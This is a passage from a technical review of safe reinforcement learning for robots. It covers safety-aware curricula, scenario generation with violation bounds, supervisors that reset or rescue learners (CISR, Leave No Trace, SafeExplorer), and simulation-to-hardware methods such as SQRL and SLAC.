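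Annealing makes this transition gradual. During the low-cost phase, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.75 over a set number of updates, so reward begins to count before the phase ends. During the high-reward phase, the weight on reward rises from 0.75 to 1. Koprulu and colleagues used annealing only in their more complicated environments, not in the safety-maze.

The width of each bell-shaped distribution also depends on how well the agent has performed in that context. In the low-cost phase, the distribution is very narrow around contexts that already meet the cost threshold, so the program stays close to these safe contexts. It is wider around high-cost ones, where the program searches more broadly.

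Two details could let unsafe contexts through. The program sorts each context by the outcome of a single episode, so a lucky run can make a dangerous goal look safe. And in the high-reward phase, the test for entering the success buffer ignores cost, so only the cost condition in the optimisation problem and the remaining weight on cost keep the curriculum out of the hazard.

The particles also move only when that brings them closer to the target, so they could get stuck if a safe route first leads away from it. In the example above, moving right would not bring a goal closer to a partner directly overhead. The tolerance may solve this in the safety-maze. Koprulu and colleagues found that SCG placed some goals over the hazard, but with tolerances so large that the agent could reach them from outside. A family of tasks without such an adjustable setting might be harder to cross.

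### Three simulated environments

Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in ten independent training runs in the safety-maze and five in each of two environments built with Safety-Gymnasium. In safety-goal, a simulated car uses distance sensors to drive around hazards and pillars. In safety-push, the agent also has to push a box to the goal, and a dead end in the layout can trap it. In all three environments, the context sets the position and tolerance of the goal.

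They compared SCG with five existing curriculum methods, none of which takes cost into account:

- CURROT.
- SPDL, an earlier method that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and an average reward condition.
- PLR, which favours tasks where the agent's predictions of reward are furthest off.
- GoalGAN, in which a network generates goals of intermediate difficulty.
- ALP-GMM, which favours tasks where the agent's performance is changing fastest.

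Three further baselines helped separate the causes. One had no curriculum and drew every context from the target distribution. Another replaced CURROT's reward condition with a cost condition. The last, NaiveSafeCURROT, required reward minus cost to reach the threshold. For example, a reward of 0.9 with a cost of 0.3 would meet a threshold of 0.6. All methods trained the policy with PPO-Lagrangian.

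In the median run, only SCG finished with zero cost and the highest success rate in all three environments. CURROT matched it in the safety-maze, with zero cost and 100% success, but had much higher regret because its agent had trained on goals inside the hazard. In the other two environments, CURROT's success rate was lower than SCG's. NaiveSafeCURROT also reached the highest median success rate in the safety-maze, but some runs fell short of it, and the version with only a cost condition was unreliable. SPDL, PLR, GoalGAN and ALP-GMM generally did worse.

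SCG also had the lowest regret among the methods that met this standard for the final policy. In safety-goal and safety-push, however, no other method met the standard, so there was nothing to compare SCG with. Among all the methods, the two simpler versions that consider cost had regret similar to or below SCG's in safety-maze, and about the same in safety-goal. Even a crude cost condition therefore seems to prevent much of the harm. SCG's clearest additional benefit is that the agent also learns the task reliably.

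The researchers tested the final policies on each goal separately. With the smallest tolerance, the policies reached every target goal at zero cost in the median run, except for a few goals just above the hazard in safety-goal. In a fourth environment, safety-passage, SCG again had the best combination of safety and success. However, five runs are too few to rule out a rare bad run.

### What each phase contributes

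To find out which parts of SCG matter, Koprulu and colleagues removed them one at a time in safety-push:

| Version | Regret during training | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCG | Lowest, together with the version without the high-reward phase | Zero cost and highest success |
| No high-reward phase | Lowest, together with full SCG | Zero cost and highest success, learned slightly more slowly |
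| No annealing | Slightly higher | Zero cost and highest success |
| No low-cost phase | Slightly higher | Unsafe in several runs |
| Neither of the first two phases | Highest | Lower success and slowest learning |

These results are for the median run, except for the note on unsafe runs. Without its first two phases, SCG is essentially CURROT with a cost condition, and this version did worst, so the cost condition alone was not enough in safety-push. Removing only the low-cost phase raised regret less than one might expect for a method that puts safety first. That phase mainly made the final policy more consistently safe.

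The results also depended on the settings. Lowering the cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 could reduce regret, but several runs ended with an unsafe policy. Annealing over 5 or 20 updates instead of 10 lowered the success rate and made regret less predictable. A researcher can find good settings by trying several in a simulator, but on a physical robot each trial would be another training run with its own accidents.

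### Low regret without learning

In the safety-maze, the agent without a curriculum had the lowest regret. At least one of its ten runs ended with a safe and successful policy, but the agent did not learn the task consistently.

Koprulu and colleagues suspect that training directly on the target can make an agent too conservative, and the rewards in the safety-maze make this plausible. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, so if it never gets there, the rewards don't show it which way to go. Every visit to the hazard raises the penalty weight, and with a cost limit of zero, nothing lowers it again. It therefore makes sense for the agent to learn to stay near the start. In the other two environments, direct training had some of the highest regret.

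The choice of PPO-Lagrangian does not seem to explain the poor results of direct training. In safety-push, agents trained directly on the target with CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS also had high regret and often failed to learn a safe and successful policy.

A curriculum can also keep regret low by avoiding the target tasks, so Koprulu and colleagues calculated how much regret each policy would have accumulated on the target distribution. In the safety-maze, this second measure took longest to level off for SCG. For much of its training, SCG's agent was safe on the tasks the curriculum gave it but would have broken the limit on the target tasks. If someone stopped training early and used the robot on the target tasks, the low regret up to that point would give false reassurance.

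Koprulu and colleagues warn that a curriculum that ignores safety costs can make an agent less safe than training directly on the target task. A reward-driven curriculum may be the worst choice for a team with a fragile robot, because it combines quick progress with goals in dangerous places.

### Using SCG on a physical robot

SCG does not guarantee a limit on how much regret will accumulate. Koprulu and colleagues suggest combining it with constrained algorithms that do guarantee safety. SCG also depends on the initial distribution. If the first contexts are unsafe, it may need several updates to find safe ones, and the agent incurs costs in the meantime. SCG learns that a context is dangerous only from costs in that context or similar ones. On hardware, someone would therefore have to choose a safe starting region, which brings back some of the manual work.

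The program must also be able to set the context before every episode. This is easy when the context is a goal position, because the program only has to send the policy a pair of coordinates. It is much harder when the context includes the friction of the floor, the weight of a load or the position of a wall. The curriculum in safety-push used about 12,000 episodes (300 updates of 40 episodes each). If each episode took a minute on hardware, including returning the box to its place, training would last 200 hours.

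Contexts with many numbers are a further difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) tested GRADIENT, another curriculum method based on the Wasserstein distance, only on discrete or low-dimensional contexts because of the computation required. SCG's contexts had three numbers. A cluttered kitchen would need many more, and it would be less clear what makes two kitchens similar.

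SCG only chooses the task. It never takes control away from the agent, even while the agent is violating the limit, so any rescue has to come from a supervisor (the subject of the next section).

### Generating scenarios to measure safety

A program can also generate situations to test how safe a trained policy is. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran train a policy with ordinary PPO, then estimate the probability that it violates a safety rule. They use the estimate to choose which situations to train the policy on next.

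After the first round of training, 1,000 episodes are recorded and labeled safe or unsafe. A safety rule can apply to single states or to a whole episode, as a limit on a vehicle's average speed does. A neural network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations have similar lists. The program then draws two boundaries in this compressed space, one around a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other around a more generous estimate. Situations between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe".

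The program also calculates two numbers, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, as lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. The first belongs to the cautious region, and comes from the formula

$$\epsilon_1 = \frac{1}{N}\left(k + m - 1 + \sqrt{2\,(k + m - 1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded episodes, $k$ the number with a violation, $m$ the number of adjustable parameters in the boundary, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 episodes contain a violation, the boundary has 11 parameters and $\delta$ is 0.001. The formula gives 8.9%, although the observed rate is only 5%. Part of the difference allows for chance, and part for the fact that the program fitted the boundary to the same episodes.

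In the second round of training, the program looks for starting positions that led to tentatively unsafe situations and restarts the agent from those positions. If the simulator allows it, an expert can place the agent in such a situation. The program then records new episodes and recalculates the bounds, since the old bounds applied to the old policy.

Prashant and Easwaran tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Each round lasted 100,000 episodes. In the second round, comparison agents either continued with ordinary PPO or switched to another method. The table includes the strongest alternative, Curriculum Adversarial Training, in which disturbances make the task harder.

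| Second round of training | Ant: bounds on violations | CartPole: bounds on violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (after the first round) | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Ordinary PPO | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
| Scenario generation | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

Scenario generation produced the narrowest bounds in both tasks, with rewards close to the best. However, much of the improvement is in the precision of the risk estimate, and the risk is still high. A policy that might break its safety rule in 18% of episodes would be unacceptable on most physical robots.

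The guarantee also rests on three assumptions. Every starting position must be safe. The cautious region must lie inside the generous one, which is reasonable because both come from the same episodes. The recorded episodes must also be representative of what the robot will meet in use. This last assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy for a robot, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. Because of the sim-to-real gap, bounds calculated in a simulator may not hold for the physical robot.

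None of these bounds limits harm during training. The first round uses an algorithm that ignores safety costs, and the second sends the agent back towards situations that may be dangerous. In a simulator, this is a sensible way to find weaknesses, many of which SCG would miss because it is more cautious. On hardware, the robot would practise most in the situations where it is most likely to break.

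## Supervisors that interrupt the learner

A curriculum can also keep the task the same and change how much protection the learner has. Turchetta and colleagues compare this with teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with a parent running alongside, and then with only knee and elbow pads. Each change depends on how well the child rides with the current protection.

A robot can get this protection from a supervisor, which may be a person, a program or a separate controller. The supervisor watches for trigger states, in which the learner is in danger or could easily get into it. When the robot enters one, the supervisor makes an intervention, which means that it takes control away from the learner and puts the robot in a safe state. This move is a reset. It may take the robot back to its starting position or only to where it was a moment ago. In this kind of curriculum,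 a stage is a period of training with one set of trigger states and one way of resetting. (A later section covers physical support, such as a robot arm that holds up a humanoid.)

### Learning to undo the task

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained the supervisor alongside the learner. Two policies take turns controlling the robot. The task policy is trained on the ordinary reward, and the reset policy is rewarded for returning the robot and its surroundings to the starting state so the next attempt can begin without human help.

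The reset policy also has a critic, which estimates how much reward the reset policy can still earn after a given action. A low estimate means that the robot will probably be unable to get back. The program uses this estimate, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a)$, to decide when to interrupt:

1. The task policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$.
2. The program compares $Q_{\text{reset}}(s, a)$ with a threshold, $Q_{\min}$.
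3. If the estimate is high enough, the robot takes the action. If it is too low, the robot does not take it, and the reset policy takes over.

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the estimate is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to learn the task.

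A critic's estimates can be badly wrong for states the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 critics from different random starting weights, and normally blocked an action if any critic's score for it fell below the threshold. With a single critic, the agent failed to learn to push a puck to a goal and still needed many manual resets.

A manual reset happens only when the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row. In the puck task, where the arm can knock the puck out of reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. When a simulated cheetah had to run along a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and finished with a higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the interruptions helped the cheetah learn because it spent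 less time stuck at the bottom.

Early on, the reset policy can return the robot to the start only from nearby states, so the program blocks any action that leads farther away. As the reset policy improves, the task policy can explore a larger area, which produces a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

Eysenbach and colleagues showed that the reset policy gets a curriculum too by swapping the roles of the two policies. The task policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the reset policy put it back. At first the program interrupted the task policy when the peg was barely out, so the reset policy had only a short way to move it. Later the program let the peg get further from the hole before interrupting. The reset policy learned to insert the peg even though it earned reward only when the peg was in. A policy that practised insertion alone never improved. The method resembles Asada and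 colleagues' Learning from Easy Missions, but the starting positions move back without a designer choosing them.

The main weakness for a fragile robot is that the critics learn from accidents. As Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has reached that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, though breaking a wineglass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments were in simulation, where the program can check directly whether the robot is back at the start. A physical robot would have to work this out from noisy sensors.

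### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Later methods reduced human help much further. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) describes VaPRL, which chooses a curriculum of starting states and trains the robot to reach them by itself. On simulated robot tasks, VaPRL needed about a thousandth as many interventions as training with a reset after every episode. But its analysis covers only environments where the robot can undo everything it does, as Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH*.

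If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of an irreversible mistake, a robot has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000. A robot that never gets outside help will almost certainly end up stuck, unless it learns to reduce the risk towards zero.

Shaik and Venkataraman tested this with a simulated point that has to move past a trap. The trap pulls harder than the point can push, so a point that enters too slowly never gets out. With the trap at its largest, nearly all runs of Leave No Trace ended inside it. When the researchers weakened the pull enough for the point to escape and changed nothing else, no run ended there. The test puts Leave No Trace at a disadvantage, because the original method could request a manual reset when it was stuck.

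They also built a supervisor that estimates whether the robot can still return and takes over when the estimate is too low. Unlike Leave No Trace, it learns from correct labels, which the simulator supplies by checking whether escape is possible. With the trap at a quarter of its full range, the share of runs that ended inside the trap fell from 63% to zero. At half, it fell from 85% to 21%, but at three-quarters it hardly changed (89% and 88%). A supervisor that used the simulator's answers directly kept the robot out of the trap at every size, so the learned supervisor had missed rescues that were possible.

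The results were worse when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. The learned supervisor predicted falls almost perfectly, but in the hardest setting tested, the cube still fell in 95% of runs. The rate was the same with no supervisor and with one that had the simulator's answers. The cube was already sliding outwards, and the arm could not reach around to block it. A warning therefore prevents damage only if it comes while the robot still has time and room to act.

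### CISR and its modified tasks

Turchetta and colleagues assume that working ways to rescue the learner already exist. In their method, CISR (pronounced "Caesar"), a supervising program called the teacher chooses from a fixed set of interventions. The learner is called the student.

The student's target task has a set of unsafe states, $\mathcal{D}$, such as crashes, and an episode ends when the student reaches one. The cost is the number of visits to unsafe states, and the usual limit $d$ applies to its expected value. Because an episode can contain at most one visit, the expected cost is the probability that an episode ends in failure.

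Intervention $i$ consists of a set of trigger states, $\mathcal{D}_i$, and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. If the teacher uses this intervention throughout a stage, the student in effect trains on a modified task:

- Outside the trigger states, everything works as in the target task.
- In a trigger state, the student's action has no effect. The reset rule determines the next state, which is always outside the trigger states.
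- The student earns no reward for that step.
- There is an extra limit, $\tau_i$, on the expected number of visits to trigger states in an episode.

If $N(\mathcal{D})$ and $N(\mathcal{D}_i)$ are the numbers of visits to unsafe states and trigger states in an episode, the student has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_i[N(\mathcal{D})] \le d_i \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}_i[N(\mathcal{D}_i)] \le \tau_i$$

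where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over episodes with intervention $i$ in place, and $d_i$ is the limit on failures during that stage. Since a rescue takes nothing off the reward, a student without the limit $\tau_i$ might learn to depend on rescues. The algorithm enforces both limits with penalty weights, much like the Lagrangian method.

### Why the student is safe

The student stays safe during learning if it starts in a safe state, every unsafe state is a trigger state, and no single action can lead from outside the trigger states to an unsafe state. A student in a trigger state goes to a safe state whatever it does, so these conditions protect it under any policy, including an untrained network that acts at random.

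The student's safety after the teacher leaves requires a different condition, $\tau_i + d_i \le d$. The modified task and the target task are identical until the first rescue, so the student has the same probability of reaching a trigger state in both, at most $\tau_i$. Even if the student failed in all of those episodes without the teacher, they would add at most $\tau_i$ to its failure rate. Episodes that never reach a trigger state are the same with or without the teacher, and they add at most $d_i$. For example, a student that meets limits of $\tau_i = 0.08$ and $d_i = 0.02$ will fail in at most 10% of episodes on its own.

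This second guarantee covers only students that have met both limits, so it does not apply to a student that still needs frequent rescues at the end of training.

### When to change the intervention

CISR's teacher works through a list of interventions. It tests the student under the current one and moves to the next if the average reward is above one threshold and the rate of rescues, which happen when the student enters trigger states, is below another. The rule resembles Toonen and Simão's promotion rule, except that it counts rescues instead of estimated cost, so a student can fail the test without causing damage. When the intervention changes, the student keeps its policy and value estimates, but the program resets the optimiser.

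A list with $K$ changes has $K+1$ interventions and $2K$ thresholds, or $3K+1$ settings in all. Turchetta and colleagues chose these settings by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive:

1. The program trains students with a few initial settings and scores each setting by the students' final reward.
2. A statistical model predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
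3. The program picks the setting with the best optimistic prediction, which favours settings that look good or that it knows little about.
4. It trains new students with that setting, adds the score to the model and repeats from step 2.

### Frozen Lake

Turchetta and colleagues first tested CISR on Frozen Lake, in which a student has to cross a ten-by-ten grid to a goal without falling into the water. The ice is slippery, so one move in five takes the student sideways. The teacher had three interventions. One returned the student to its previous square when it came next to water, and another did the same when it came within two squares of water. The third sent the student back to the start when it came next to water.

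Allowing two changes of intervention meant tuning seven settings, which took 30 students. The table shows averages over three repetitions of the whole procedure.

| Supervision | Success after training | Failures per student during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| One step back, next to water | 85.0% | 0 |
| One step back, within two squares | 82.7% | 0 |
| Back to the start | 0% | 0 |
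| Older teaching rule | 57.4% | 0 |
| Tuned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |

All the supervised students trained without failures, as expected from the first guarantee. Their success differed because some interventions let the student learn better than others.

Sending the student back to the start every time prevented it from exploring far enough to find the goal. Moving it back one step let it find the goal, but its success rate then levelled off because it could recover from mistakes that would be fatal in the target task. The tuned curriculum began with the one-step reset and later switched to the full reset, which worked well as a final stage for students that had already learned where the goal was. The older teaching rule did worse because it had to test the interventions from scratch on each student.

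### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad. The ground around the pad is rugged and changes every episode, and the craft cannot sense its distance from this ground. The teacher therefore intervenes when the craft leaves a funnel-shaped space above the pad, or comes down over the pad too fast or too tilted. The teacher then moves the craft to a safer position and stops its motion.

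The tuned curriculum started with a narrow funnel, which keeps the craft almost directly above the pad, and then switched to a wide one, which lets it approach from the side.

| Supervision | Failures per student during training | Success after training | Failure rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
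| Tuned curriculum | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

(The two rates for the narrow funnel add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be slightly off.)

Both fixed interventions prevented nearly all training failures, but the students they produced flew less well. Students with only the narrow funnel learned quickly and then stopped improving, because they never experienced most of the space around the pad. The wide funnel was closer to the target task but harder to explore, and students learned slowly. Starting with the narrow funnel let students learn the basic skill before they had to use it in the larger space.

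The curriculum reduced training failures by a factor of about 770. Its final policy was slightly less safe than the one trained without a teacher, but this difference may be due to chance. Over three repetitions of the whole procedure, including the tuning, success averaged 89.2% with the curriculum and 88.5% without it. The few remaining training failures show that the interventions did not fully meet the conditions for safety during learning.

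A finished student fails 10.5% of its unsupervised landings, so on average it has more crashes in its first 16 than in all its training. The researchers tested students without a teacher for 200,000 steps. A well-trained craft takes between 150 and 250 steps to land, so each test probably included about 100 crashes. On a physical craft, that test would do far more damage than the training. CISR's design allows a teacher to protect students during tests too, although this makes the students look worse than they are.

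### Objections to CISR

CISR works only if someone knows which states are dangerous and has a rescue that works in all of them. Turchetta and colleagues argue that this takes much less knowledge than solving the task itself. The teacher does not need to know how to land the craft, and whoever designs the interventions needs only a rough idea of how it moves near danger. They cite aircraft stall prevention and collision avoidance as systems that already intervene reliably. The sliding cube is a counterexample, since no controller could save it in time. For such a hazard, the interventions would have to trigger much earlier, before the cube starts to slide, which might rule out much of the useful pushing.

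Tuning the teacher also requires training many students. Results in Lunar Lander varied so much that Turchetta and colleagues trained ten students with each of 14 settings. These 140 students took 1.5 million steps each, or 210 million in total. If each failed between 1.0 and 3.4 times, as with the fixed interventions, tuning involved between 140 and about 480 training failures. That is still fewer than a single student had without a teacher, but it excludes crashes in unsupervised tests.

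Turchetta and colleagues argue that a curriculum tuned once can serve many later students. They reused theirs, without retuning it, on students with noisy position sensors. These students landed successfully 86.7% of the time after 3 failures in training, compared with 85.5% after 1,652 failures without a teacher. Students with a smaller network did about as well with the curriculum as without it, but failed about twice in training instead of 1,368 times. The researchers suggest tuning a teacher in simulation and then using it with physical robots, but did not try this.

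Toonen and Simão object that Leave No Trace and CISR both define safety too narrowly, as reversibility. The objection is fair to Leave No Trace, but CISR is more flexible because a designer can list any state as unsafe, whether or not the robot could recover from it. However, CISR ends the episode at the first unsafe state, so it cannot express a limit such as 25 light contacts per episode. Toonen and Simão add that both methods must train additional agents, whereas their own curriculum needs only the robot itself.

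The student may also come to rely on rescue, as happened on Frozen Lake with the one-step reset. CISR limits the number of rescues, but students trained only with that reset were also limited to an average of one rescue per ten episodes, and their performance still levelled off. Switching to a stricter intervention seems to have prevented this.

### Interventions that stay on

Turchetta and colleagues assume that CISR's interventions end with training. The interventions may depend on laboratory equipment, such as motion-capture cameras that track the robot from outside. There is less reason to switch off a supervisor that can travel with the robot. If it stays on, it becomes a safety filter, a permanent part of the robot that checks the policy's actions and replaces dangerous ones. Turchetta and colleagues expect any safety controller practical enough for use after training to become part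 of the robot in this way.

If the supervisor is later removed, the policy has to be safe by itself, so relying on rescue is a serious fault. Some reliance is acceptable with a permanent filter, as long as the filter and the policy are safe together. In that case, a team should test them together and record how often the filter acts. It should also test the policy alone to find out what would happen if the filter failed.

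### How rescues distort learning

Rescues also affect what the robot learns. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) examine this effect in PPO, using a recovery policy that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, but it is designed for actions chosen by the current policy. During a rescue, the recovery policy chooses the actions instead.

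Suppose a robot is tipping over and its policy proposes to lean further. The recovery policy takes over and straightens the robot, which walks on and earns a good reward. If the program has recorded the policy's proposal, as some methods do, PPO will make leaning further more likely, although the robot never took that action.

Yang and colleagues used a probability ratio to correct a similar mismatch, but that ratio does not work if the recovery policy is deterministic, as many controllers are. Such a controller always produces the same action in a given state, so there is no spread of probabilities to divide by.

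SafeExplorer instead leaves the rescue steps out when it adjusts the probabilities of actions. The direction in which to change the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R \sum_{t:\ s_t \in \text{safe region}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the episode, including what followed any rescue. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the physics. Only the policy's choices depend on its weights, so the other factors drop out of the derivative. If a rescue fails and the robot falls, the lost reward still counts against the actions that led there.

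The formula gives the correct direction, on average, for improving the policy and the recovery policy as a pair. It doesn't directly improve how the policy performs alone. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery policy as a permanent fallback, so they care about how the pair performs.

The program also replaces the critic's estimates during a rescue with values calculated from how the rescue ended. The learner imitates the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful rescues.

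The safe region limits how far the robot's height and tilt may depart from a normal upright posture. It starts very small and grows at a steady rate, so the recovery policy gradually intervenes less. This curriculum reduces protection on a fixed schedule, without testing whether the robot is ready for more freedom.

### Falls with SafeExplorer

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: the two-dimensional HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and the Unitree Go1, a commercial quadruped. Each robot had a separate recovery policy that had already learned to stabilise it. The table gives average falls over ten training runs.

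| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer earned about as much reward as PPO or more. The last column is the fairer figure for a team that has to train its own recovery policy. The team could train that policy in a simulator or a protective rig, where falls do little damage. If it then reused the policy over 40 training runs, the reductions would rise to about 200, 29 and 18 times.

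SafeExplorer's advantage over constrained algorithms is less clear than its advantage over PPO. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian fell 9 times and CPO 17 times, without any recovery policy. On Ant, CPO fell 838 times, about as often as SafeExplorer. SafeExplorer's advantage in both cases was a higher reward. It clearly had the fewest falls only on Go1, with 830 against 12,859 for PPO-Lagrangian and 37,364 for CPO.

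Correcting the bias alone was not enough. On HalfCheetah, the version with only the corrected formula earned the lowest reward of all versions tested. On Ant, imitating successful rescues mattered most. The recovery policy there was weak, and 8.7% of rescues ended in a fall. Full SafeExplorer reached the researchers' target reward in all ten runs, while each version without imitation did so in at most two.

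A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak ones led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend first testing a recovery policy by starting it in states from which the robot would otherwise fall and counting how often it prevents the fall. In their Walker2D experiments, this test predicted the outcome of training, while the reward the recovery policy had earned in its own training did not.

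They also switched the recovery policy off after training to see how much each robot depended on it. Ant still did well, falling 90 times in the test, compared with 939 times for a robot trained with plain PPO. Go1 earned less reward without the recovery policy, which was still acting in about 5% of steps at the end of training.

All of this was in simulation, and Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim the method is ready to train a physical robot from scratch. Go1's 16 million steps would take about 44 hours on hardware, so 830 falls would mean roughly one every three minutes. They suggest a team could also use SafeExplorer to fine-tune a policy already trained in simulation.

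## Simulation first, then the physical robot

The simulated Go1 in the SafeExplorer experiments fell 830 times without any physical damage. A simulator is therefore an attractive first stage for a curriculum that ends on a physical robot, provided that some of what the robot learns in simulation carries over to the hardware.

The simplest approach is to transfer the complete policy from simulation to the physical robot. If the policy works immediately, the robot never has to explore. If it doesn't, researchers must improve the simulator or continue training on the hardware, where mistakes can again cause damage. To make training on the hardware safer, researchers have also transferred an estimate of which actions are dangerous, a restricted set of actions, or the ability to recover from a fall.

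### An estimate of danger

Srinivasan and colleagues developed an early version of this idea, called SQRL. It pre-trains the agent in a setting where failures are acceptable, then fine-tunes it on the target task, where they are not. Pre-training could take place in a simulator, or on a robot that moves slowly or has a person standing by.

During pre-training, the program trains a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, along with a second network called a safety critic. The critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure, such as a fall. It learns from the rule

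$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{safe}}(s', a')\bigr] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount, set to 0.7 by default. The designer only has to say what counts as a failure. The critic works out which earlier states and actions lead to one.

In fine-tuning, the critic limits what the robot may try:

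1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The program discards those whose estimated danger is above a threshold, by default 0.1.
3. It picks one of the remaining actions, favouring those the policy considers more likely.
4. If no action passes, it picks the one with the lowest estimate.

In the experiments, the action chosen in the fourth step usually steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode.

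Because of the discount, the critic gives little weight to distant falls. A fall that is certain to happen in $n$ steps gets an estimate of $0.7^n$, which is 0.12 for six steps and 0.08 for seven. With the default threshold, the program would therefore allow an action that makes a fall unavoidable seven steps later. This suits a robot that can recover within a few steps, but it would not help with the sliding cube in the previous section, where the arm needed an early warning.

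Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks, each with an easier version for pre-training. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route. It fell into the lava in only 1% of attempts during fine-tuning. In the second, a quadruped that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning. A quadruped pre-trained on the same task but using plain Soft Actor-Critic fell about three times as often.

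The third task was to turn a cube with a five-fingered hand. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method but did not learn to turn it as well as plain Soft Actor-Critic did. The larger rotations in the target task may have required movements that the critic had learned to avoid.

A designer can adjust how cautious the agent is by changing the threshold. At 0.05, the agent in the first task took the long way round the lava, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold during pre-training, because trying different values on the target task would be dangerous.

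The SQRL paper also proves that every policy tried during fine-tuning stays below the threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, a safe action must always exist, and pre-training must have covered every state and action the robot will later meet. A robot moved from a simulator to a real floor is likely to break the last condition within minutes. SQRL's experiments did not test such a move, because both phases ran in simulation.

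### A safer set of actions

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) trained a policy on a physical robot, a Tiago with two arms on a wheeled base. The policy has to set 17 numbers at each step: three for the base, two for the head camera and six for each gripper. Choosing all 17 at random would make learning slow and would probably cause collisions. The team therefore used simulation to build a smaller set of actions, and let the robot explore only within that set.

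**In the simulator**, a network called the decoder learns to turn a short command into 50 steps of movement, which last five seconds in total. With the settings used, there are $4^5$, or 1,024, possible commands. The simulation is crude and contains no task. For the whiteboard tasks, it has a board the robot can touch but no marks to wipe off. Building each scene took less than 20 minutes.

Since there is no task to reward, the decoder is trained to make different commands have different effects. Each part $Z^i$ of a command should control one feature $S^i$ of the scene, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, and have little effect on the other features, $S^{\neg i}$. The objective is

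$$\sum_i \Bigl[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \Bigr]$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The team recommends a small $\lambda$, such as 0.1, because some features cannot change independently.

A decoder trained on this objective alone might learn that slamming an arm into the table is a very distinctive effect. The team therefore adds a safety term to the reward:

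$$r_{\text{safe}} = -0.01\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.1\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2 - 0.2\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}} - 0.05\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{force}}$$

The four parts penalise large actions, abrupt changes from the previous action $a_{\text{prev}}$, collisions and excessive force. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its event occurs and 0 otherwise, so a light collision adds a penalty of 0.2 and a crash with excessive force adds 0.25, only slightly more. The penalties are fixed, with no cost limit, and discourage unsafe movements without ruling them out.

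On the physical robot, the program freezes the decoder and trains a new policy that uses camera images and joint readings to choose commands. Training begins with 60 random commands, which take about five minutes. The robot is still exploring at random, but among movements that the decoder has learned to keep fairly smooth and free of collisions. If a command works slightly differently than in the simulator, the policy can learn this from the real reward and choose another.

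Each task took 50 minutes of real-world training, or 30,000 steps. Because each command lasts 50 steps, the policy made only about 600 decisions.

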